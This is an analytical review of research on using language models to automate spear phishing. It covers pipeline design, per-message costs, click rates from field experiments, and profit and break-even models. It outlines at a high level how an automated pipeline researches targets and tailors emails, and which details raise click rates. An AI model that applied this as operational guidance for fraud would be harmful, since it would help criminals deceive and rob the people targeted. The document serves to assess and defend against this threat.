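Researching the recipient by hand takes longer than writing the message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), timed themselves as they researched four people and wrote each of them a tailored email. They spent an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds gathering public information and 10 minutes and 10 seconds writing, about 34 minutes per email. A model that did only the writing would save less than a third of that time, so software would also have to do the research to save most of it.

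### A pipeline that starts from an email address

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built a generation pipeline that does both jobs. They tested it on the staff of a German university as part of the university's regular phishing awareness training, and presented the results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. The pipeline needs only a list of email addresses and works in three stages:

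1. Software searches the web and gathers public facts about the owner of each address.
2. A language model summarises those facts in a short profile.
3. A language model writes a message to fit the profile.

For the choir treasurer, the choir's website might list her role and the concert date. The profile would combine these, and the message would be a question about the invoice for the hall.

The pipeline produced 4,010 messages in about 50 hours on a single processor, or one every 45 seconds. Almost 30 of those hours went into picking out the relevant facts and compiling the profiles, so research was the larger part of the job for the software too. The researchers assumed that an attacker would rent the processor for $2 an hour, or about $100 in total. Web searches cost another $20, which brings the total to $120, or 3 cents per message. (The introduction to the paper instead gives $150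 for 3,310 messages, or about 4.5 cents each.)

For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 messages by hand at seven minutes each, five for research and two for writing. That was a time limit, so it doesn't show how long a careful attacker would take. Heiding and colleagues took almost five times as long, partly because they tried to collect as much information as their software usually found. The hand-written messages in the university study also drew somewhat more clicks than the automated ones.

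*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, describes this kind of attack as economically viable even for criminals with small budgets. But the 3-cent figure leaves out the work of building the pipeline and adapting a model to the task. It also leaves out the time the researchers spent reading every message before sending it, although they removed only four.

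More seriously, the software could find public information about only 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees, or 52 percent. The others could receive only generic phishing. University staff probably have a larger public presence than most people, since departments list them on websites and conferences publish their names. To tailor a message to every employee, an attacker would need another source of facts about the rest, and the 3 cents doesn't include its cost.

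### Model fees and a minute of human time

Heiding and colleagues paid AI companies for each use of their models. Their software researched each person and wrote the email for about 4 cents in fees, and they allow another cent for sending it. Two research groups that paid for computing in different ways arrived at similar costs, between 3 and 5 cents per message.

The software built an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88 percent of cases. In another 8 percent it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4 percent it profiled the wrong person. Participants had given their university and field of study when they signed up, which helped the software distinguish people with common names. It would probably fail more often if it started with less information.

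Errors alone add little to the cost. If an attacker has to throw away 12 percent of the messages, each remaining one costs 5.7 cents instead of 5. Having a person look for the errors adds much more. Heiding and colleagues tested a version in which a person could correct the profile and the email, and found that checking a message took about a minute even when it needed no changes. At average US earnings of $34.55 an hour, that minute costs 58 cents, more than ten times as much as producing and sending the message. At $2.25 an hour, their figure for the global average wage, it costs just under 4 cents.

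Heiding and colleagues' profit estimates still include one minute of human time for each automated message. This is reasonable for a campaign of a few thousand messages, but a million would take 16,667 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A campaign of that size is practical only if nobody reads the messages before they go out. The case for mass tailoring therefore depends on Carlini and colleagues' argument that criminals can tolerate mistakes, because checking the messages would cost more than everything else in the pipeline.

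### Lower figures that cover less of the work

Other published figures are lower, mostly because they leave out the research on each recipient. *Utilising Generative AI To Improve Practical Spear Phishing Training* (Green and Alam, 2025) describes a University of Gloucestershire tool that companies could use to train their employees. It took an average of 17.5 seconds per message, so it could write to 1,000 employees in less than five hours. The company supplies each employee's name, job title, employer and sector, so the tool does no research. Czybik and colleagues' pipeline took about 19 seconds per message once the profile was ready, which suggests that research explains most of the difference in speed, although the two groups used different computers.

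Green and Alam don't give a cost in money, but at $2 an hour for a processor, 17.5 seconds of processing would cost about 1 cent. They didn't send any of the messages. In a trial with 60 responses, the tool failed to produce a usable email 8.6 percent of the time.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026) gives the lowest estimate, between 0.2 and 0.4 cents to generate an email, assuming the attacker has already collected the target's social media posts. That looks too low for some of the models in the study. For the most successful one, the cost comes to about 1.2 cents when calculated from the paper's own figures for the amount of text and its example prices, which is still very little.

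The researchers also counted the names of people, places and organisations in the emails. A typical email contained 17 to 50, but only one or two details came from the target's posts, and the model made up most of the rest. A made-up colleague or event could reveal that the email is fake.

In 2023, Hazell put the cost of 1,000 tailored emails at $10, but the targets were politicians with encyclopedia pages. Since then, researchers have shown that software can also research many less prominent people, at a total cost of a few cents.

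### The average cost, including construction

An attacker also has to pay for the pipeline itself. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours to develop, equivalent to five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, the average wage they give for a machine learning engineer, this comes to $16,120. If each message then costs 5 cents, the average cost depends almost entirely on how many the attacker sends:

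| Messages sent | Construction cost per message | Average cost per message |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $16.12 | $16.17 |
| 10,000 | $1.61 | $1.66 |
| 100,000 | $0.16 | $0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.02 | $0.07 |

Producing one tailored message by hand takes 34 minutes, which costs $19.58 at the US wage and $1.28 at the global average. The pipeline becomes cheaper than manual work after about 825 messages at the US wage and about 13,000 at the global average.

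The result also depends on how much care the human worker takes. Seven minutes of work, the limit in the university study, costs $4.03 at the US wage and 26 cents at the global average. The pipeline would have to send about 4,000 messages to recover its construction cost at the US wage, and about 76,000 at the global average. An attacker targeting a single company may never send that many.

The comparison with low-wage labour slightly overstates the pipeline's relative cost, because it combines a programmer paid at US rates with a writer paid at the global average. A criminal who can hire a writer for $2.25 an hour can probably find a programmer for much less than $62. The writer may also research and write more slowly than the researchers did, especially in a foreign language.

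People can also save time by writing one email for a group. The human experts in Heiding and colleagues' experiment sent the same email to everyone in their group of about 25, offering a research project that would appeal to students and academics in many fields. If 34 minutes of work produces an email that suits 25 people, the labour costs 78 cents per recipient at the US wage and 5 cents at the global average, which is about the running cost of the automated version. This works only when the recipients have a lot in common, so a pipeline has a bigger advantage when they are as different as a choir treasurer and a delivery driver.

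### Why construction may get cheaper

The $16,120 estimate comes from one research project and includes tools for sending emails, tracking clicks and analysing results. The key steps of Hazell's simpler setup took only a few hours. Heiding and colleagues point out that downloading an open-weight model and asking it for emails doesn't produce an automated system that works on a large scale. Czybik and colleagues, however, describe their pipeline as straightforward to implement.

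Language models that write software could reduce the work further. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes advanced malware that AI wrote almost entirely, probably under one person's direction. According to CTech's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, it was operational in less than a week. If someone could build a phishing pipeline in one 40-hour week at the same $62 an hour, the fixed cost would fall to $2,480, and the average cost per message for 10,000 messages from $1.66 to 30 cents.

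VoidLink is spyware, though, and Check Point Research presents it as an example of what a capable malware developer can do with AI. It is good evidence that a skilled person can now build complicated criminal software quickly, but weaker evidence of what people without those skills can do.

They may be able to buy the software instead. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) reports that phishing kits have begun to combine functions that buyers previously had to get from several sellers and connect themselves. A seller can spread the cost of development over many customers. Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025) reports a one-off price of $1,000 for one AI-based kit. At that price, 17 sales would cover the $16,120. A buyer who sent 10,000 messages at 5 cents each would pay an average of 15 cents per message, including the price of the kit.

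That calculation assumes that the kit does everything the research pipelines do. A kit can generate many versions of a message without looking up anything about its recipients, in which case the buyer gets variety but little tailoring. The saving also matters mainly for smaller campaigns. Someone sending a million messages would save less than 2 cents on each by buying the kit, because most of the 7 cents is running cost.

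### Delivery, replies and cashing out

The pipelines show that software can research and write a tailored message for a few cents if enough information about the recipient is public. That is far cheaper than human labour but expensive compared with traditional spam.

*All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, an article about research by the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, quotes them as pricing bulk spam at $20 to $50 per million emails. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) give a retail price of $60 per million and add that the people who run the sending networks pay much less. At 3 cents each, a million tailored messages cost $30,000 to produce, 500 to 1,500 times what it once cost to send a million generic ones.

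The old spam prices are for sending, whereas the 3 cents covers only research and writing, so an attacker would also have to pay for delivery. The university study can't show how much, because the university had told its spam filter to let the messages through. Heiding and colleagues sent theirs through ordinary filters, but only to 101 people. Their allowance of 1 cent per message would come to $10,000 for a million, and it might not be enough once email providers had noticed a campaign of that size. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* predicts that delivery will become the main difficulty again now that models can write the messages.

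Both research groups also stopped measuring once a recipient clicked. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high. In a fraud that depends on conversation, that time could easily cost more than the messages. Suppose one recipient in 100 replies and each reply takes a person 20 minutes to handle. At the US wage, this adds 11.5 cents to the cost of every message sent, more than twice the 5 cents for producing and sending it. At the global average wage, it adds 0.75 cents. If tailoring doubles the number of replies, it also doubles this added cost.

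## Whether people fall for automatically tailored messages

Spending a few cents on a tailored message makes sense for an attacker only if it fools more people than a generic one. To measure the difference, researchers have to send both kinds to similar people and count the clicks. Few have done so, partly because it means using people's personal details to deceive them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites such ethical concerns as a reason for having volunteers judge how suspicious its emails looked, instead of testing them on the people they were about.

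### A field experiment on university staff

Over two weeks, Czybik and colleagues sent one phishing email to each of 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany. The recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and students with university jobs.

The researchers grouped employees by what their software could find about them online. Of the 4,010 employees with some public information, 100 chosen at random received an email that a senior researcher had tailored by hand. The researchers sorted the other 3,910 into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile the pipeline had written about each person. In each of these groups, 200 people chosen at random received generic phishing, and the remaining 3,310 across the three groups received automatically tailored emails. The 3,731 employees without public information all received generic phishing.

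One of the two generic messages was a fake request to reset the password for the university's file-sharing service, taken from a human-written template that the university had used in earlier training. A language model wrote the other, an invitation to a survey about communication within the university. The tailored emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences, seminars and possible collaborations.

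In a study by Czybik and colleagues, recipients clicked on 10.4 percent of the automatically tailored emails that arrived (330 of 3,177) and 24.2 percent of the hand-tailored ones (24 of 99). The click rate was 3.7 percent for the generic message written by the model and 4.1 percent for the one written by a person. Czybik and colleagues report the rate for automatically tailored emails as 10.0 percent because they divide the clicks by all 3,310 emails sent, whereas their other rates count only emails that arrived.

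Real attackers would face different conditions. A week before the first email, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete suspicious emails without clicking. It also exempted the emails from its spam filter, so the rates apply only to messages that reach the inbox. The pipeline used small open-weight models, which were weaker than the commercial models of the time and are far behind those of late 2026.

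Czybik and colleagues think that the warning and the weak models made their click rates a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. This is plausible for the rates themselves, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often without a warning. But a warning may not affect tailored and generic messages equally, so the ratio between their click rates could be too high or too low. Staff at this university had practice in spotting fake password resets in particular. In 2024, two similar messages drew clicks from 5.3 percent of academic staff and 7.0 percent of other staff. If the human-written generic message in the experiment had also reached 7 percent, the tailored emails would have drawn about 1.5 times as many clicks instead of 2.5 times.

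### Comparing people with a public presence

Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated tailoring "almost triples" the click rate. However, everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while 3,731 of the 4,331 people who received a generic one had none. People whom a search engine can find may also differ from their colleagues in how they use email. An appendix to the paper makes it possible to separate the two kinds of recipient:

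| Type of email | Clicks, people with public information | Clicks, people without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tailored by hand | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | none sent |
| Tailored automatically | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | none sent |
| Generic, written by a model | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

People with public information clicked on the model-written generic message about twice as often as people without it. Unused accounts may explain part of this difference. About 21 percent of these emails failed to reach people without public information, compared with 12 percent for people with it, and some accounts that accept mail may not be checked regularly.

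Among people who had public information available about them, automatically tailored messages drew 1.5 times as many clicks as the model-written generic message and 2.1 times as many as the human-written one. Both ratios are uncertain because the generic groups were small. If tailoring had no effect, a gap as wide as the one with the model-written message would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, just missing the usual standard for statistical significance. The true ratio for that comparison could plausibly be from about 1 to 2.4. The gap with the human-written message is harder to attribute to chance, but that message was the password reset that staff had practice in spotting.

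Whether tailoring is profitable for an attacker could depend on whether it multiplies clicks by 1.5 or by almost 3. In the earlier illustration, 1.5 times as many clicks added 5 cents to the 10 cents that each message earned. Heiding and colleagues estimate that producing and sending a tailored message also costs 5 cents, so the attacker would gain almost nothing. With 2.7 times as many clicks, tailoring would add 17 cents, well above that cost.

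Even among people with public information about them, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personal details, because the tailored emails also used different pretexts from the generic ones. A conference invitation may appeal to academics more than a survey does. To isolate that effect, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same invitations without the personal details.

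The comparison between automated and hand-tailored emails is fairer. The researcher who wrote by hand used the same invented senders as the software and the same number of web pages per person, five. The hand-tailored emails went to a random sample of the employees with public information, who clicked more than twice as often as the people who received automated emails. With only 99 recipients, the true click rate for hand-tailored emails could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above the 10.4 percent for automated emails.

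Tailoring can apparently raise click rates a great deal when done well, but these small models did it much less well than a person. Czybik and colleagues treat the human result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That seems unjustified, because another writer, or the same one with more than seven minutes per email, might have done better.

### The origin of the 54 percent figure

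Heiding and colleagues found much higher click rates in a much smaller experiment. They randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email about a research workshop, 12 percent clicked (3 of 26 people). The rate was 54 percent (13 of 24) for an email written by human experts, 54 percent (14 of 26) for fully automated tailored emails, and 56 percent (14 of 25) for automated emails that people had checked and could improve.

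The volunteers had responded to flyers and university mailing lists that offered a $5 gift card or donation. When they signed up, they stated their university and field of study and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They were expecting messages from strangers about their interests, and some may have felt they ought to read them. Nobody had warned them about phishing. Many were also students or researchers who would welcome the kind of opportunity the emails offered. One participant said they were applying for similar research programs. Even the adapted spam exceeded the researchers' prediction of a click rate below 5 percent.

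The experiment also used leading commercial models from 2024, which probably wrote better emails than the small models in the university study. But how participants were recruited could alone explain much of the difference in click rates, so the 54 percent rate is weak evidence of how often people would click in an ordinary inbox.

The comparison between groups is more informative than the click rates themselves, because the researchers assigned people at random. It is strong evidence that the automated emails drew more clicks than the particular spam email used as the control, but weak evidence of how many more. With about 25 people per group, the true click rate could be anywhere from 36 to 71 percent for the automated emails and from 4 to 29 percent for the control, and the ratio between them could be from 1.5 to 14. The control email was also cruder than the others, so part of the gap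 may come from better writing rather than tailoring.

The experiment also doesn't establish that automated emails work as well as those written by human experts. With groups this small, either kind could be better by more than 25 percentage points and the results might still look equal. The comparison is harder to interpret because, in 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link mistakenly extended past the intended words to the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73 percent), compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as intended (38 percent). Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link may have attracted attention or made the email look more human, but they note that the difference may be due to chance.

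Others have repeated the figures without any of these qualifications. Microsoft (2025) gives a click rate of 54 percent for AI-automated phishing emails and 12 percent for "standard attempts" in its *Digital Defense Report*. Another Microsoft document lists the same numbers under the heading "Speed". PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* repeats them as a general fact about phishing.

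The Microsoft report cites the preprint of Heiding and colleagues' study for the claim that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Both of the report's click rates also match the study's, so they almost certainly come from the same experiment. If so, the "4.5 times" in the headline is based on 14 clicks in one group of volunteers and 3 in another.

### Messages written for a group

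The experts in Heiding and colleagues' experiment wrote one email for their whole group of recipients, and it drew about as many clicks as the emails the software wrote for each person separately. Even excluding the recipients affected by the link error, the experts' email had about three times the click rate of the adapted spam. When recipients have a lot in common, a message that suits the whole group may achieve much of what individual tailoring would.

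Two larger experiments tested model-written messages of this kind, not tailored to individuals. *Lateral phishing with large language models* (Mazal Bethany and colleagues, 2025) studied lateral phishing, which appears to come from inside the recipient's organisation. Czybik and colleagues list 9,129 participants for this study, all at one university, and report that the model's emails were as effective as human-written ones. The human writers were communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

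Marie Weinz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of emerging phishing threats*, tested traditional, QR-code and model-written phishing on employees of three organisations. Czybik and colleagues' summary reports that the study had 36,699 participants, that click rates sometimes exceeded 30 percent, particularly at smaller companies, and that the model-written emails sometimes outperformed traditional ones.

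These studies are good evidence that a model can replace a skilled writer, but they don't show what happens when every recipient gets a different message. They also show how much click rates depend on the organisation and the pretext, so we can't tell which emails were better by comparing a rate of 30 percent at one company with 10 percent at a university.

### Why more detail can help or hurt

Francia and colleagues asked the 180 US workers in their survey for their employer, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name, and a project the two shared. A model then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of the four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose what they would do with it, which produced 1,436 usable ratings.

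Participants said they would open the link 31.9 percent of the time at the lowest level, where the email mentioned only the employer. The share was about 36 percent at both middle levels and 43.0 percent at the highest. Adding a name, a job title and responsibilities may have helped slightly, but the survey was too small to be sure. Only the highest level, which added a coworker and a shared project, was clearly different from the lowest. Those details are often harder to find on a public website than a job title.

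Emails in which someone mentioned the participant's coworker did best. For these, 47.3 percent of participants said they would click, compared with 31.0 percent for emails from a department or organisation. But all the emails that mentioned a coworker were also at the highest level of detail, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the coworker's name.

Tailoring also changed what people said they would do instead of clicking. They chose to report the email in 37 percent of these responses at the lowest level of tailoring and 28 percent at the highest, while the share in which they chose to delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. If people do the same at work, security staff will receive fewer warnings about tailored campaigns, which could help an attacker as much as a few extra clicks.

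When participants explained their reactions in their own words, they counted an email's fit with their work in its favour 220 times and against it 109 times. One participant rejected an email because it told them to fetch their lesson plans, and they didn't make any. Participants were also suspicious of how the message arrived, and 58 of 62 comments on this were negative. They said that a real colleague would have called or used the company's chat program, but software can't infer how people in a workplace communicate from a job title on a public website.

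The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the mistakes came mostly from what the model added or assumed. A pipeline that collects its own facts will also get some of the facts wrong, so Francia and colleagues' survey probably shows tailoring under better conditions than an attacker would have. But the participants knew the emails were fake, which may have made them more critical.

More surprisingly, Czybik and colleagues found in the university experiment that tailoring made the least difference for people with the longest profiles, about whom the pipeline had the most information. This group clicked on 6.3 percent of the automatically tailored emails, compared with 5.6 percent for the generic message written by a model and 5.3 percent for the one written by a human. People with short and medium-length profiles clicked on 12.7 and 12.1 percent of the tailored emails, respectively.

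Czybik and colleagues suspect that the models handled long profiles badly. Emails tended to stick closely to the facts when the software found only a few about someone, but when it found a lot, the model paraphrased more and was less faithful to the person's actual work. To test this, they measured how much vocabulary the source material, the profile and the email shared. The profiles of people with more public information did share fewer words with their sources.

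The evidence that the emails themselves halved the click rate is weaker. The typical email reused 17 percent of the words in the longest profiles and 18 percent of the words in the others, a difference that seems far too small to have that effect. A longer profile would also lower the percentage even if the email contained just as many personal details.

Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are harder to fool with the kind of invitation that the pipeline favoured. Many may be established academics who receive dubious conference invitations every week and have learned to ignore them. They don't seem to have been much more careful about phishing in general, since they clicked on the generic messages only slightly less often than other people with public information. The experiment can't distinguish between this explanation and poor use of the profiles.

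A smaller experiment suggests that choosing the right detail matters. For *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni used a pipeline that starts from an email address and searches social media for the owner's interests. Of 28 students who received a tailored email, 8 clicked, compared with 1 of 28 who were due to receive a generic one. The comparison is weak because the students weren't randomly assigned. The first group had volunteered in cybersecurity and machine learning courses, while the university's IT department supplied the second.

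Within the tailored group, 7 of 14 students clicked when the topic matched something on their social media profiles, but only 1 of 14 did when it was irrelevant or generic. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked. Maroni concludes that a correct name is essential, but five people are too few to establish this. Since 8 of the 28 students clicked, a group of five chosen at random would include none of them about one time in six. The difference by topic is less likely to be a coincidence, although students with informative public profiles may also respond to email differently from the others.

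Maroni's pipeline often got these details wrong. In a separate test on people with personal websites or blogs, it found the correct name only about half the time and chose a relevant topic about as often. Heiding and colleagues' software did much better, but it started with each person's university and field. If tailoring works mainly when the pipeline identifies the right person and a topic they care about, a small improvement in its research could raise the click rate more than a large improvement in its writing.

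### What a trial with current models would need

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably write more effective emails. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71 percent of their automated emails from 2024 needed no changes, up from 25 percent in 2023. In a small trial with consenting participants, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their own models. The click rate for their hand-tailored emails also shows that the public information at TU Braunschweig could be used to write much more persuasive messages than the pipeline produced.

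To settle the question, a trial would randomly assign people about whom some public information exists to different groups. One group would get emails that a current model had tailored automatically, and another would get the same emails without the personal details. The difference in clicks between these two groups would show what tailoring adds. Other groups would get hand-tailored emails or generic ones. The generic emails would need several pretexts, so that the result didn't depend on one that the recipients had already learned to recognise.

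Each group would also need about 950 people to give the researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 6.8 and 10.4 percent. At TU Braunschweig, only 264 people with public information received the model-written generic email. Participants should come from several workplaces outside universities, where staff may have a smaller public presence and less interest in conferences. Ideally, they would have agreed months earlier to occasional tests, which would reduce the ethical problem without putting them on alert when the emails arrived. The researchers would leave the spam filter on and report both how many emails reached the inbox and how many of those led to a click.

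Such a trial should also last long enough for people to adapt. Researchers could send the same people tailored emails over several months and see whether the tenth works as well as the first. Heiding and colleagues, Czybik and colleagues and Maroni each sent every participant only one email. If attackers sent tailored messages to everyone, the choir treasurer might receive several a week and soon learn that a mention of Saturday's concert doesn't show that the sender is genuine. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the large profits they estimate may last only until people adjust.

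## Whether clicks turn into enough money

A click earns an attacker money only if it leads to a successful fraud. Heiding and colleagues built an economic model to estimate whether this happens often enough to make automated tailoring profitable.

### The profit model

The expected revenue from one message is the product of three numbers:

revenue = payoff × click rate × conversion rate

The payoff is the average amount a successful fraud brings in. Heiding and colleagues then subtract the fees for running the model and sending the email, and the cost of labour, which is the time a person spends on the message multiplied by an hourly wage. They count labour as a cost because the attacker could have spent that time working an ordinary job. A profit of zero therefore means phishing pays as well as a job, and an attacker with a small negative profit may still be making money.

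They set the payoff at $136 for every method and took the click rates from their own experiment with 101 volunteers. They assumed 15 minutes of work for each generic email, 30 for one by human experts, 1 for a fully automated one, and about 4.4 for an automated one that a person checks and improves. They set fees at 1 cent per message without AI and 5 cents with it, and used either the US average wage ($34.55 an hour) or the global average ($2.25).

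They found no credible estimate of the conversion rate for phishing, so they used three figures from legitimate online marketing. The lowest, 0.6 percent, is for real estate, and the highest, 7.9 percent, is for food and drink. The median across industries is 2.35 percent.

With the median conversion rate, a fully automated message brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72. Fees take 5 cents and a minute of work at the global wage takes just under 4 cents, which leaves $1.63. At 60 messages an hour, the attacker makes $98 an hour more than in an ordinary job. The table gives the profit per hour for each method:

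| Wage and conversion rate | Generic | Human experts | Automated | Automated and checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US, 0.6% | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| US, 2.35% | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| US, 7.9% | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |
| Global, 0.6% | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 | $7.7 |
| Global, 2.35% | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 | $39.7 |
| Global, 7.9% | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 | $141.1 |

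Full automation earns the most in every row. Emails that a person checked drew slightly more clicks, but not nearly enough to cover the cost of the extra time. The claim that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is harder to check, because the profit from manual work is so close to zero. At the global wage, automated phishing earns about 80 times as much as human experts at the median conversion rate and 36 times as much at the highest. At the lowest rate, the experts lose money, so the ratio is meaningless.

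The hourly figures leave out the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues estimate it costs to build the pipeline. At the global wage, an attacker recovers this cost after 2,832 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest. The same calculation at the US wage gives about 3,100 targets at the highest rate and 14,700 at the median, but at the lowest rate the attacker never recovers the cost.

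Heiding and colleagues also write that automation is more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. Their inputs don't support this at the global wage they use for the comparison. At that wage, an expert's email costs only about a dollar more than an automated one, so the savings cover the cost of the pipeline after roughly 15,600 messages. At the US wage, just under 1,000 messages are enough.

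The figures for generic phishing have a bigger problem, because they assume 15 minutes of work for every message, while an attacker writes a generic email once and sends it to thousands of people. If the labour per message is close to zero, each generic message in this experiment would earn about 36 cents after sending costs at the median conversion rate. Generic phishing would then be profitable, and tailoring would have to earn more than 36 cents per message to be worthwhile.

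### Where the $136 comes from

Heiding and colleagues describe the model's $136 payoff as an industry estimate. Comparitech's *State of phishing* gives the same figure as the average loss per phishing victim in the FBI's 2021 data, down from $225 in 2020. That average comes from 323,972 reports and $44.2 million in losses, according to Trusted Reviews' *These are the FBI’s top online crimes*. The payoff is therefore probably a 2021 average. By 2025, the average loss per complaint had risen about eightfold, to more than $1,100.

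Neither average measures what a thief earns from a successful fraud. Some complainants presumably lost nothing, so the average already includes failed attempts. Multiplying it by a conversion rate counts those failures twice, which makes the estimated payoff too low. But the averages may also overstate a thief's earnings, because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, banks recover some of the money, and accomplices may take a share. In the model, the chance of fooling someone is unrelated to how much they have to lose, which may be wrong if wealthier people have better protection.

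### Measured conversion rates

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the marketing figures could be too low or too high. People who fall for the email may be unusually easy to deceive again, or they may recognise the fraud once they see the website. A shopper also has to decide whether a product is worth its price, whereas typing in a password seems to cost nothing.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured conversion in real spam without sending any of their own. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to send spam, and changed the links in some of its messages. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

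One campaign advertised an online pharmacy, and Herley later used it as the example of mass spam with a tiny return. Of 10,522 visitors to the copied site, 28 (0.27 percent) tried to buy something. Two other campaigns offered a program disguised as postcard software. The criminals' version would have taken over the visitor's computer. A little over 8 percent of visitors ran the program in each campaign (316 of 3,827 and 225 of 2,721).

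These rates happen to cover roughly the same range as the marketing figures. The thirtyfold difference between them is probably due in large part to what visitors had to do: pharmacy customers had to be willing to spend money, while postcard visitors only had to open a file. Neither rate applies directly to password theft, and Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against using their results to justify assumptions in other contexts. The spam is also 18 years old, and the researchers counted attempts to buy as sales, although nobody could complete a purchase on the copied site.

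Revenue per click was also much lower than in the profit model. The 28 purchases would have brought in 26 cents per visitor, compared with $3.20 under the model's $136 payoff and 2.35 percent conversion rate. Sending the pharmacy emails at the prices spammers then charged would have cost more than $25,000, over nine times the revenue. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators also ran the pharmacy campaign, because the campaign made little sense for anyone who had to pay for delivery.

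The best evidence on phishing itself comes from *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Many fake websites load images and other files from the company they imitate, so the company can see some of the visits. Working with a large financial company that phishers often impersonated, the researchers matched a year of these visits to customer accounts. Of the customers they could identify, 7.42 percent later had a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after visiting a fake page.

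This is close to the highest rate in the profit model. Oest and colleagues consider it a lower bound, because they couldn't follow unidentified visitors or see fraud at other companies. They also helped the company secure some accounts before thieves could use them. But the figure covers only people who already had an account at the company, and someone without one might click on the same link and have nothing there to steal.

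Customers the company recognised produced about 4.8 million of the recorded page events, and other visitors who didn't appear to be automated produced 10.8 million. If none of those others lost money, the conversion rate would be closer to 2.3 percent. This estimate is rough because it counts page events rather than people, and some of the traffic came from the attackers testing their sites. Some customers may also have lost money through a different fraud. The company didn't disclose how much customers lost, so the study provides much better evidence about the conversion rate than about the payoff.

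These rates are also hard to combine with the click rates from experiments. Staff at TU Braunschweig clicked mostly on invitations and other academic messages, while the customers in *Sunrise to Sunset* had reached an imitation of a financial website. A choir treasurer who opens a link about Saturday's concert may become suspicious when the next page asks for her bank password. Multiplying the click rate of one fraud by the conversion rate of another could greatly overstate what either would earn.

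### How sensitive the profit is

The profit model uses the volunteers' click rate of 54 percent. Replacing it with the 10 percent rate from TU Braunschweig, at the median conversion rate and the global wage, lowers revenue per message from $1.72 to 32 cents. Profit falls proportionally more, from $1.63 to 23 cents, because costs stay the same. The attacker would need about 69,000 targets to recover the cost of the pipeline, instead of about 9,900.

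The next table gives the break-even number of targets at the global wage. The last column uses the FBI's average loss per complaint in 2025, about $1,127, instead of the $136 payoff.

| Conversion rate | 54% click, $136 payoff | 10% click, $136 payoff | 10% click, $1,127 payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never | 27,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | 69,000 | 6,300 |
| 7.9% | 2,832 | 16,000 | 1,800 |

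If 10 percent of recipients click, clicks convert at the lowest rate, and each success pays $136, a message earns about 8.2 cents and costs 8.75, so the attacker loses money at any scale. Skipping the minute of human checking would make a profit of about 3 cents per message, but the attacker would need about 510,000 targets to pay for the pipeline. The larger payoff more than makes up for the lower click rate, so uncertainty about how much a successful fraud brings in matters at least as much as the dispute over whether 10 or 54 percent of people click.

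These calculations compare tailored phishing with an ordinary job, but an attacker who could send generic phishing instead would care only about the extra profit from tailoring. Among TU Braunschweig staff with public information, the click rate was 10.4 percent for tailored emails and 6.8 percent for model-written generic ones. With a $136 payoff and the median conversion rate, the additional clicks are worth 11.5 cents per message. Tailoring adds nearly 8 cents in costs per message, which leaves less than 4 cents to pay for the pipeline, so the attacker would have to send about 430,000 messages to recover its cost. With the $1,127 payoff, about 18,000 would be enough. At the lowest conversion rate and a $136 payoff, the attacker would make more from generic phishing.

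All of this assumes that a person who clicks on a tailored message is as likely to lose money as one who clicks on a generic message. Nobody has measured this. Tailoring might draw in cautious people who leave as soon as they see the website, or it might make people trust the website more.

### The time after the click

The profit model leaves out the work of turning clicks into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. This omission matters more if the attacker spends time on every click rather than only on successful frauds. At the median conversion rate, about 43 people click for every one who loses money, so if each click takes five minutes of somebody's time, each success takes about three and a half hours. That labour costs $8 at the global wage, a small part of a $136 payoff, but $123 at the US wage, nearly all of it. At the lowest conversion rate, the labour for each success costs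 $31 at the global wage and $480 at the US wage.

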